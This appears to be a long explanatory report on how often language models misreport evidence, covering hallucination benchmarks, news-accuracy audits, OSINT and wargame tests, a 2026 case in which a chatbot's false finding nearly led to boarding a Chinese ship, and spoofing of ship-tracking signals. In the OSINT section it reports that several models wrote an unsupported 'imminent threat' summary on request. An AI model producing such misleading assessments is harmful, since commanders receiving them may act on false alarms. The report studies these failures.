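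The model is prompted to summarise an article using only its text, without inferring anything. A second model then scores the summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the article, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, so one with a single invented detail counts the same as one with six. Articles that the model declines to summarise are excluded.

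Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. Several more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, exceeded 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, reached 13.6 per cent. Rates were higher for difficult articles and generally rose with length. Those are all 2025 models. For newer ones, Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026) gives leaderboard figures from March 2026 of 10.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Intelligibberish is an anonymous website and therefore a weak source, but its figures are close to those Vectara published for the previous generation.

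Oddly, models built for harder reasoning are worse at summarising. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, suggests that a long chain of thought gives a model more chances to depart from the source. Another possible explanation is that stronger models draw more inferences, which Vectara's prompt forbids even when they are sound and clearly marked. The published rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

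The scorer makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper from Vectara itself, acknowledges that specialised detectors and general models used as judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations. Such mistakes can hide real differences between models. Suppose a scorer catches 80 per cent of bad summaries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones (invented figures). A model that hallucinates in 2 per cent of its summaries would get a published rate of

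$$0.8 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.5\%$$

and a model that hallucinates in 10 per cent would get 12.5 per cent. The second model is five times worse but would look only twice as bad.

### From one claim to a long report

A rate of 10 per cent per summary may sound tolerable for a short text that someone will check. Intelligence reports are often longer. The earlier calculation for a 50-claim summary works for any length. With $n$ claims, each with a probability $p$ of being wrong, and independent errors, the chance of at least one error is

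$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

At a 1 per cent error rate per claim, a report with 40 claims contains at least one error about 33 per cent of the time.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 40 claims | 200 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | over 99.9% |

The error rate in the middle row is close to those on the leaderboard. A 10 per cent error rate per summary corresponds to about 1 per cent per claim if a typical summary there makes ten claims, which is a guess. For 95 per cent of 40-claim reports to be free of errors, the error rate per claim would have to fall to about 0.13 per cent.

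A model's errors can depend on its earlier ones. *HalluHard*, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, found that on tasks requiring citations, models hallucinated more in later turns because they built on their own mistakes. Between 3 and 20 per cent of incorrect references reappeared. On coding tasks, errors tended to decline in later turns because the requests became narrower. The benchmark remained hard for leading models even when they could search the web.

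Clustering concentrates the same number of errors in fewer reports. At an error rate of 1 per cent per claim, a hundred 40-claim reports contain about 40 errors. If those errors always came in groups of four, only about ten reports would be affected, each with four errors that might well support one another. A reader who finds that a doubtful claim fits the rest of the report may take this as confirmation, even though all four errors have the same origin.

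### Why the rates differ so much

Lenz, a site that collects claims and sources, cites a comparison in which xAI's Grok-3 had an error rate of 2.1 per cent on Vectara's original summary test and 94 per cent on a *Columbia Journalism Review* test of citation accuracy. The comparison is second-hand and covers an older model, but the two results are compatible because the tests measured different abilities. Vectara gave the model a short article to summarise, while the *Review* tested whether it could cite news articles correctly. A model could understand an article and still name the wrong source. An analyst needs a model that can do both, and a low error rate on summaries doesn't show that its citations are reliable.

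Hallucination rates also depend on the denominator. CodingFleet reports that GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall without documents. The second figure covers only the 43 per cent of questions that the model did not answer correctly. In 86 per cent of those cases it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so it answered about 37 per cent of all questions wrongly. The hallucination rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, but it is easily mistaken for the share of answers that are false.

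Vectara's change of test set shows how much error rates depend on the difficulty of the articles. Some models had rates below 1 per cent on the old articles, but hardly any come close to that on the new ones. A buyer who read "under 1 per cent" in a brochure would need to ask which articles the test used, how long they were and who decided what counted as an error. Intelligence reports full of abbreviations and technical terms are probably more like the electronics manual than the magazine article.

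### News questions

Checking answers by hand is slower than automatic scoring but avoids the scorer's mistakes. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, took this approach with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists from the broadcasters then checked the answers. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. The assistants had to find suitable sources before reporting them, so the task was closer to open-source analysis than Vectara's is.

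The journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. None of these rates counts source errors alone. The sourcing rate includes both claims that the cited page does not support and answers with no link. Gemini raised the average considerably, with significant sourcing issues in 72 per cent of its answers. The other three assistants had significant issues of any kind in about 34 per cent of theirs. The four were nearly equal on accuracy, with problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers.

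An analyst who sees quotation marks will assume that the words are exact, but of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12 per cent had significant problems with them. A British union leader had told the BBC that her members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". Perplexity quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is similar, and in a news summary the harm is slight, but the exact wording of an intercepted order might be the most important evidence in it.

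The assistants also confused the order of events. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that included the date of his death. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the cited BBC article, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. In a crisis, it can matter a great deal whether an army mobilised before or after its neighbour did.

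Assistants did worst on stories whose facts changed quickly. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, attributed some of the confusion to assistants combining articles published at different times. Early warning consists largely of questions like the one about the earthquake. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, including extra questions that some broadcasters added.

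The assistants did somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study, which collected answers in December 2024. Among answers to the BBC's own questions, the share with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The share with significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but a difference that size could arise by chance about one time in ten, because the earlier study had only 362 answers and the later one 237. The two studies also used different versions of some products.

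The study has limits as a guide to military tools. It tested free assistants that are now more than a year old, and broadcasters who compete with AI companies for readers marked the answers. But later work gives little reason to think that the problem was limited to that study. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research body repeated the exercise and presented similar results in January 2026. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so lend credibility to conspiracy theories. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

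Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec, with a summary and a specific web address for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that he received 839 addresses, of which 311 led to an actual article. Only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary, or about one in six of the addresses given. ChatGPT also added that one incident had "reignited the debate" on rural road safety, a phrase that would seem natural in a news story or an intelligence summary, but the article mentioned no debate and Roy knew of none.

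### Tests on open-source intelligence

In *Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs in OSINT Investigations*, Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research tested models on open-source intelligence (OSINT), a task closer to an analyst's. They invented an organisation called the CtrlZ Society and gave it an online footprint that included social media posts, a code repository, a Telegram message, a domain registration record and a news article. They gave this material to eight families of models and asked each for a full investigation that separated verified facts from inferences and linked every claim to a source. Because the organisation was fictional, a model could not have learned about it in training, so anything it added to the material had to be an inference or an invention.

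Many of the models inferred that the society might be in Iceland because it had registered its website through a company that the paper describes as Icelandic. This is weak evidence, since people often use such companies to hide where they are. When the researchers asked about possible mistakes, every model acknowledged that the inference might be wrong. That doubt would have been more useful in the original report, where it could have warned analysts who did not already suspect an error.

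The effect of pressure from the user depended on the request. When asked whether the society had links to foreign intelligence services, all eight models said there was no evidence of any. When told that several analysts considered it an emerging extremist group, the models disagreed with that view and gave reasons, although the results table marks Mistral's resistance as only partial. The researchers then asked for a short intelligence-style summary asserting that the society was a credible and imminent threat. According to the paper's text, most models refused, but its table marks five of the eight (Gemini, Meta, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) as complying. Meta's model called the society an "increasingly imminent threat" to state and corporate infrastructure.

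A false summary written on instruction can mislead a commander, who may receive it without the instruction and see only an alarming assessment in the usual format. The model has arguably not made a mistake about the evidence in such a case, because it did what it was told, and the person who gave the instruction knows what they asked for. Meta's model failed in this way even though it had the top rating for tracing claims to evidence.

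Baloyi and colleagues' results are more useful as examples than as measurements, because the team used one invented case and rated models high, medium or low without counting errors. Some of the models were old by the time the team presented the work in 2026, including Claude 3 and Qwen 2.5, which date from 2024. The researchers rated Claude 3 high on every quality they graded, but it also added claims that they thought could be inaccurate.

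*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested language models in a working system instead of on a fixed dataset. The system monitors posts on X without human direction and displays geopolitical events as they unfold. The thesis found that the system's design affected how well the models performed, and that they were weak at handling adversarial content and producing analysis. Its abstract gives no error rates. Vectara's test covers neither weakness, because its articles contain no posts written to mislead and its prompt forbids analysis.

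### Missing and contradictory reports

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how nine models plan military action when information is incomplete or inconsistent. Each model wrote a plan for 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. The models included GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were current when the tests took place in January and February 2026, and three small models that can run on a laptop. The models then repeated the scenarios with 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the information missing, or with the same shares replaced by conflicting reports from apparently credible sources.

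Each plan was scored for "decision quality", with up to three points for choosing the right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting one's own troops, and the total was converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This score measures how good the plan is, and only indirectly whether the model reported its evidence correctly. For example, a model could misstate an enemy's troop numbers and still pick a sensible plan.

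Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.84 with complete information. Its score fell to 0.82 with 20 per cent of the information missing, 0.74 with 40 per cent missing and 0.52 with 60 per cent missing. Contradictions lowered it more, to 0.48 when 40 per cent of the information was replaced. According to Li and colleagues, models short of information usually relied on whatever simple numbers remained, such as troop counts, rather than becoming cautious or asking for clarification. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. If one post put the *Marit Holm*'s docking on Tuesday and another put it on Thursday, a model that behaved this way would report one of the days as fact, and the analyst would not learn of the conflict.

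The size of the drops in scores is harder to interpret, because any planner would do worse without the sentences that mention the main targets, and Li and colleagues give no scores for human officers working with the same gaps. In the contradictory condition, they replaced true information with conflicting reports, so some of the truth may have been impossible to recover. Their observation that models picked one report and ignored the other is more informative than the scores, but they based it on reading outputs and did not report how often it happened.

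Another weakness of the scoring is that three of the tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, also served as the judges. Li and colleagues found that model judges and human experts agreed in 89 per cent of cases on average across 27 scenarios. But that comparison concerned whether plans complied with the laws of war, so it doesn't show that the judges scored decision quality well.

The scenarios resemble a staff college exercise more than the work of an intelligence analyst. In the published example, the model plays a commander whose capital is under attack and who must reopen a supply route past a building next to a maternity hospital. The prompt lists the number of tank shells, the height of the building and the age of the troops in tidy annexes. A real commander would rarely get information this orderly, and someone would first have to assemble it from messier reports, where a source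 error could enter.

The example also shows an error that the score may not capture. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters, then based its plan on convincing the enemy that they were about to attack. It also turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into sniper teams, although the prompt gave them no such training or equipment. The plan may lose points under the rubric, but the rubric has no category for contradicting the evidence.

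Other wargame studies are less relevant to how often models misreport evidence. For example, Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, scored how aggressively a small model acted when it played several countries in a crisis. That score doesn't measure how accurately a model reads its reports, since a model could choose peaceful actions throughout while misreading every one.

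### What public tests leave out

All of these tests used text or web pages, so they provide no evidence about how well a model describes a radar track or an infrared image. A system that combines sensor data with written reports needs separate tests for each kind of input and for the combination. A model might summarise a report correctly and read a track correctly, then wrongly treat them as describing the same object.

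No public test uses classified reporting. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, points out that the questions worth an intelligence service's time come with incomplete, ambiguous and often contradictory information. The articles in Vectara's test, by contrast, are mostly complete and written to be understood. An intelligence service could run the same kind of test on its own files, and may have, but outsiders can't see the results. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* still lists as an open research question how the US Air Force could verify that a model meets the intelligence community's analytic standards, which include tracing judgements to their sources.

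Testing on real warning feeds is harder still. Attacks are so rare that a realistic test would need a very large number of ordinary events with a few missile launches among them. Recordings of missile tests and past false alarms could supply some of the difficult cases, but governments generally do not publish them. Even with those recordings, testers would have to simulate a large nuclear attack, because no sensor has ever recorded one.

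## How a false AI finding became a trusted intelligence report

At least one failure involving classified reporting has become public. On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, which an analyst had produced with a chatbot's help.

### The Chinese ship

The episode took place in the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about some intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) from government files. It answered that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this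 finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out across the military.

Commanders planned to intercept the ship. CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air, with two sources for each detail. Officials did not look more closely at the report until just before the operation. They then found that the analyst had used AI to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the boarding did not go ahead. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

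This account comes from four people whom CNN does not name. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command where the intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, although a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

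Other gaps make it harder to learn from the case. Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer, so the answer may have contained a caveat that the analyst left out. It is also unclear how close the two countries came to a clash. "Preparing to board" could mean that the team was still in a briefing room or already in a boat, and "almost started a war" is one person's judgement of what China would have done.

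### Hallucination or misclassification

CNN calls the error a hallucination, but it also says, more specifically, that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. That sounds more like a misclassification, in which the chatbot gave the wrong label to something that really was on the manifest. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. Human analysts at US intelligence agencies made a similar one in 2002, when they judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was buying for ordinary rockets were meant for uranium centrifuges.

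If the chatbot's answer was that the manifest listed nuclear components, both words apply, as they did to the *Marit Holm*'s "rocket-motor casings". If the answer was only that the goods could serve a weapons programme, it was an inference, and AI may have added the false certainty when it rewrote the finding as a report. "Misidentification" is the safest term until someone publishes the text.

Whether the chatbot invented an item or misclassified a real one affects which check would have caught the error. A search of the manifest would expose an invented item, but catching a misclassified one requires knowing what the material is normally used for. A tool that traces each claim to its source would take the reader to the right line of the manifest, but the reader might then make the same mistake as the chatbot.

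### How the signs of doubt disappeared

Raw intelligence usually comes with signs of how reliable it is. An intercepted message may have gaps or a translator's note, and a ship-tracking page has a web address that a colleague can check. When the chatbot combined such material, the analyst received a single conclusion instead of several pieces of evidence with different weaknesses.

The analyst still knew that the conclusion came from a chatbot. The second use of AI hid this from everyone else, because the report reached officers in a format they were used to trusting. It apparently had no prominent AI label, since officials discovered the use of AI only when they investigated it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, by contrast, labels its automated products as machine-generated.

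Trusting the format was not foolish. Writing a standard report used to take a trained person some time, and that person would normally have looked at the evidence along the way. The format was therefore a fair sign that someone had checked the finding. How good a sign it is depends on how often checked and unchecked findings end up in that format:

$$\frac{P(\text{checked} \mid \text{format})}{P(\text{unchecked} \mid \text{format})} = \frac{P(\text{format} \mid \text{checked})}{P(\text{format} \mid \text{unchecked})} \times \frac{P(\text{checked})}{P(\text{unchecked})}$$

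Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of checked findings and 10 per cent of unchecked ones become standard reports. A finding in the standard format then has nine times higher odds of having been checked. If AI can format any finding in seconds, the share of unchecked findings that become standard reports may also rise to 90 per cent, and the format is then no longer evidence of checking. An officer with twenty years' experience of the old reports will probably trust the new ones just as much.

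Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the US standards for analysis, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty and separate evidence from judgement. A report with the required wording can still present a false AI finding as reliable, because a language model can write a convincing paragraph on source quality even if no one has assessed the sources.

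CNN's sources also described conditions that make such errors more likely. They said different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the output. Some older officials thought AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster. One source said there had been other hallucinations in the intelligence community since the tools spread, but gave no number.

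### Comparison with circular reporting

Intelligence services have long known a related problem called circular reporting. A claim from one source reaches an analyst by several routes, perhaps through an allied service and a newspaper, so several sources seem to agree. The analyst may even mistake their own earlier report, reworded and sent back by an ally, for confirmation.

Mistaking one source for several can greatly inflate an analyst's confidence. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and that a report of the parts is five times as likely if they are on board as if they are not. One report raises the chance to about 5 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to about 56 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by five. If all three come from the same informant, the chance is still about 5 per cent.

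The ship case resembles circular reporting in that the reader could not see where the claim came from. Circular reporting leads readers to overestimate the number of sources. In the ship case, the false claim reached commanders in a single report, so it was not circular reporting as far as anyone has said. The officers apparently mistook a chatbot's interpretation for an analyst's finding.

Combining sources with a chatbot can still produce a milder version of the same mistake. The chatbot may use a web page to interpret a vague intercept, so that the intercept adds little support of its own. A reader told that the finding draws on both open-source material and intercepts may nevertheless assume that each supports it independently. If a false report stayed in a document store, another analyst's chatbot could also retrieve it later and use it as evidence for the same claim. CNN does not say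 whether the military withdrew the report from its systems.

News coverage of the case shows how easily one account can look like several. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributes the two phrases to two different sources, although CNN attributes both to one, and its headline changes weapons components to "nuclear arms". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run *Global Times*, attributes the same phrases to CNN's "sources". The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage, which is plausible but does not appear in CNN's text. All three articles rely on CNN's investigation for the incident itself, so they do not independently confirm it.

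### The strike on a school in Minab

A deadlier failure in the same war had a different cause. On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings by 2018. A US analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the analyst used a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, which dates from the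 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry.

People disagree about how much AI contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) wrote in March that the site was probably on a target list the military had compiled over decades. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because comparing satellite images more closely or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

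Later reports give AI a larger role. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation, citing officials involved in it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays the officials' view that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, other intelligence and language-model summaries for planning strikes. The staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

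These accounts are compatible, because people let the record go out of date and others may then have skipped a check they thought the software was doing. But there were other reasons for a missed check. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. No member of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site. It is hard to judge how much each factor mattered while the full investigation remains unpublished, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes. The article also points out that no available reporting shows that an AI system decided to attack the school.

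Nothing published about Minab describes a hallucination. The database contained a false description of the building, and software that repeated it would have been accurately reporting its source. In the ship case, the chatbot introduced the error. A model that stuck to its source might have prevented the ship report, but it would not have helped at the school, where staff needed to connect the 2019 note to the target list. Software could help make that connection. Palantir has since added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they miss.

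### Calls for an investigation

Within days of CNN's report, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. They asked them to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate both incidents, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). The senators referred only to a "potential AI-hallucination" in the ship case. They also asked whether other serious failures had gone undisclosed, and criticised the Pentagon's AI strategy for treating governance as an obstacle.

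The senators wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that no intelligence product contains AI-generated errors. No service could guarantee this, since human analysts make errors too. A more practical rule would require someone other than the author to compare a report with its evidence before the military acts on it.

On 14 October the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports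 that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The staffing figures predate CNN's report and don't show what went wrong with the ship, but they suggest that few people were available to set common rules for checking.

Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited both incidents in a 29 October letter to President Trump that was mainly about his own use of chatbots. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that they asked for a briefing by 11 November. They raised the possibility that the military had attacked the school on a chatbot's advice, which goes further than the published evidence. No inspector general appears to have announced an investigation of the ship case by the end of October 2026.

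### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, as Central Command staff reportedly did at Minab. It also leads to errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, as the analyst did with the chatbot's answer.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about two thirds of cases, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

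In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, participants' overconfidence and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

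This fits what several of CNN's sources said, that young analysts, who have grown up with these tools, are more likely to trust them uncritically. Using a chatbot every day may give people the modest knowledge that Horowitz and Kahn found most dangerous. But their participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the advice they received was a simple identification. Professional analysts may do better, or may do worse when short of time.

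Language models give advice in prose, which can be persuasive in itself. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal, Wu and colleagues asked 80 people to check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong.

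Visible doubt helps people judge an AI's answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Reformatting a chatbot's answer as an official report can remove such phrases.

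But automation bias can explain only part of the ship case. Participants in these experiments knew when their advice came from a machine. The analyst also knew the finding came from a machine, but the officers planning the boarding apparently did not. They trusted a colleague's report, so training them to be wary of AI would have made little difference unless they had known AI was involved.

### What the people in the loop did

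Keeping a human in the loop, which Pentagon officials often promise in response to worries about AI, did not stop the false claim in the ship case. Humans were involved at every stage. An analyst chose the question, accepted the answer and sent out the report, and commanders decided to act on it. The claim got through because the analyst apparently did not check the answer closely enough against the evidence, and the commanders had only the finished report.

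Adding reviewers would not necessarily have helped. If three reviewers each check the evidence independently and each have a 50 per cent chance of catching an error, the error has a 12.5 per cent chance of getting past all three. If the second and third read only the version that the first approved, they may be unable to catch it, and its chance of getting through stays near 50 per cent.

People stopped the operation in the end, which was a real success for human control. The officials who examined the report had access to the underlying material and time to read it, and somebody had the authority to call off the boarding. But CNN does not report what prompted the officials to examine the report. If a routine review before any boarding caught the error, the system worked, though aircraft were already in the air. But if one officer happened to find the report odd, another false report might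 get through because nobody notices a problem.

The case may also make human checking look better than it is, because people discovered this error before acting on it. They might discover a false report that leads to a boarding when the crew opens the wrong crates, but they might never discover one that only makes an analyst slightly more suspicious of a ship.

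## What spoofing is and how it reaches a model

In spoofing, an adversary deliberately gives a system false or crafted input so that it reaches a wrong conclusion. No public account of the ship case suggests that an adversary misled the chatbot.

*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025), a *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear warning, treats hallucination and spoofing as one problem when it refers to "hallucinations and spoofing—in which large language models predict inaccurate patterns or facts". This describes hallucination fairly well, but a spoofed model may not have predicted anything inaccurately. Suppose an adversary forges an order sending a missile brigade to its launch sites, and a model reads it and concludes that the brigade will probably move. The model has reasoned correctly from false evidence, and a good human analyst might have reached the same conclusion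 from the same document.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system misread its own sensors and reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. This incident, which opens the essay, was neither spoofing nor hallucination, because no enemy had tampered with the system and it contained no language model.

Spoofing and hallucination need different tests. Evaluators can estimate how often a model hallucinates by running it on a sample of ordinary documents. That estimate is a poor guide to how the model will perform against an adversary, who looks for inputs that make it fail and can reuse them.

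An adversary can also undermine the cross-check between satellites and radars by making their errors coincide. If each produced a false alarm on one night in 1,000, independently of the other, both would do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years. An adversary who could deceive both systems could cause the two false alarms on the same night, whenever it wanted.

Dumbacher wants humans to keep control of nuclear warning until engineers can prevent both hallucination and spoofing. Engineers can reduce hallucination by changing the model, but no change to the model stops someone from forging an order. Human control doesn't stop forgery either. In several of the dangers Dumbacher describes, leaders believe a deepfake (a convincingly faked video, image or recording) and no language model is involved. She may still be right to keep humans in charge, because whichever failure produced a warning,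 people can check it by telephoning someone or waiting for another satellite pass.

### Jamming and propaganda

Spoofing gives a receiver a false signal that it accepts, whereas jamming drowns out the signal so that the receiver gets nothing useful. A jammed navigation set usually loses its position, and the crew can see that something is wrong, but a spoofed set displays a position as usual. In a warning system, either can hide a real attack, and spoofing can also create the appearance of an attack that isn't happening.

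News reports often use "jamming" to mean both jamming and spoofing. Jacobs, in *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, describes jamming as overwhelming a receiver with "counterfeit or high-power signals", which includes spoofing. Satellite navigation signals are easy to drown out or imitate because they are faint by the time they reach the ground. Jacobs compares them to a 20-watt bulb lighting the whole Earth.

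Propaganda works by changing what people believe. A few weeks after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, a deepfake, presumably meant for soldiers, showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. If a monitoring program collected the video and a model summarised it as a surrender order, the model would be wrong for the same reason as a deceived soldier, even though nobody had set out to deceive a model. Intent is usually the hardest part of a spoofing case to establish, and in several of the cases below only the people responsible know what they wanted.

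### False signals and records

Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts the ship's name, position, course and speed by radio. Tracking companies collect these broadcasts and sell maps and records based on them. The position normally comes from the ship's satellite-navigation receiver, so a false navigation signal makes the ship broadcast a false position even if its crew is honest. Someone can also broadcast messages for a ship that isn't there, since AIS messages carry no proof of who sent them. Either deception requires a suitable transmitter within range or a way to insert false data into a tracking company's collection, but no access to the model that later processes the records.

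The war with Iran has produced many examples. Analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence counted at least 1,000 civilian ships with navigation trouble in the first days after 28 February 2026, according to The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation*. Some recorded routes ran in straight lines across land. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 10 March ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in a line towards the Strait of Hormuz. The tracking company MarineTraffic noticed because the apparent movements didn't match the headings the ships reported. A maritime security centre logged more than 600 episodes of satellite-navigation interference in the region in 24 hours.

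The vessel-tracking company Pole Star Global found suspicious positions for 231 of 3,396 ships, about 7%. Its press release, *The Strait of Hormuz Has Become a Digital Minefield*, describes a tanker that appeared to travel at 102 knots. Rigzone's *Ship Signals Erratic as Hormuz Tensions Escalate* reports that in May, tracking data placed roughly 120 ships inland near Abu Dhabi, moving at nearly 50 knots. A simple speed limit in the software would catch the tanker's record and most of the inland ones.

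The false positions that put ships inland were probably accidental. An analyst quoted by Rigzone thought that Gulf states had switched on electronic warfare systems after Iranian missile and drone attacks, and that shipping data "got caught in the crossfire". If so, the false signals were meant for missiles and drones, not the tracking companies. Software that reads ship records would be just as wrong as if somebody had targeted it.

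A case from November 2026 looks more deliberate. Around 21 November, a very large oil tanker called *Khat Shekan* appeared on tracking sites under an Iranian flag, apparently sailing past the US naval blockade. The monitoring group TankerTrackers said within hours that the tanker did not exist, and satellite images showed no ship making the journey, according to FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026). The day after the signal appeared, President Trump said that any Iranian ship trying to break the blockade would end up "at the bottom of the sea". gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) notes that the tanker had no track record, which was one reason for doubt.

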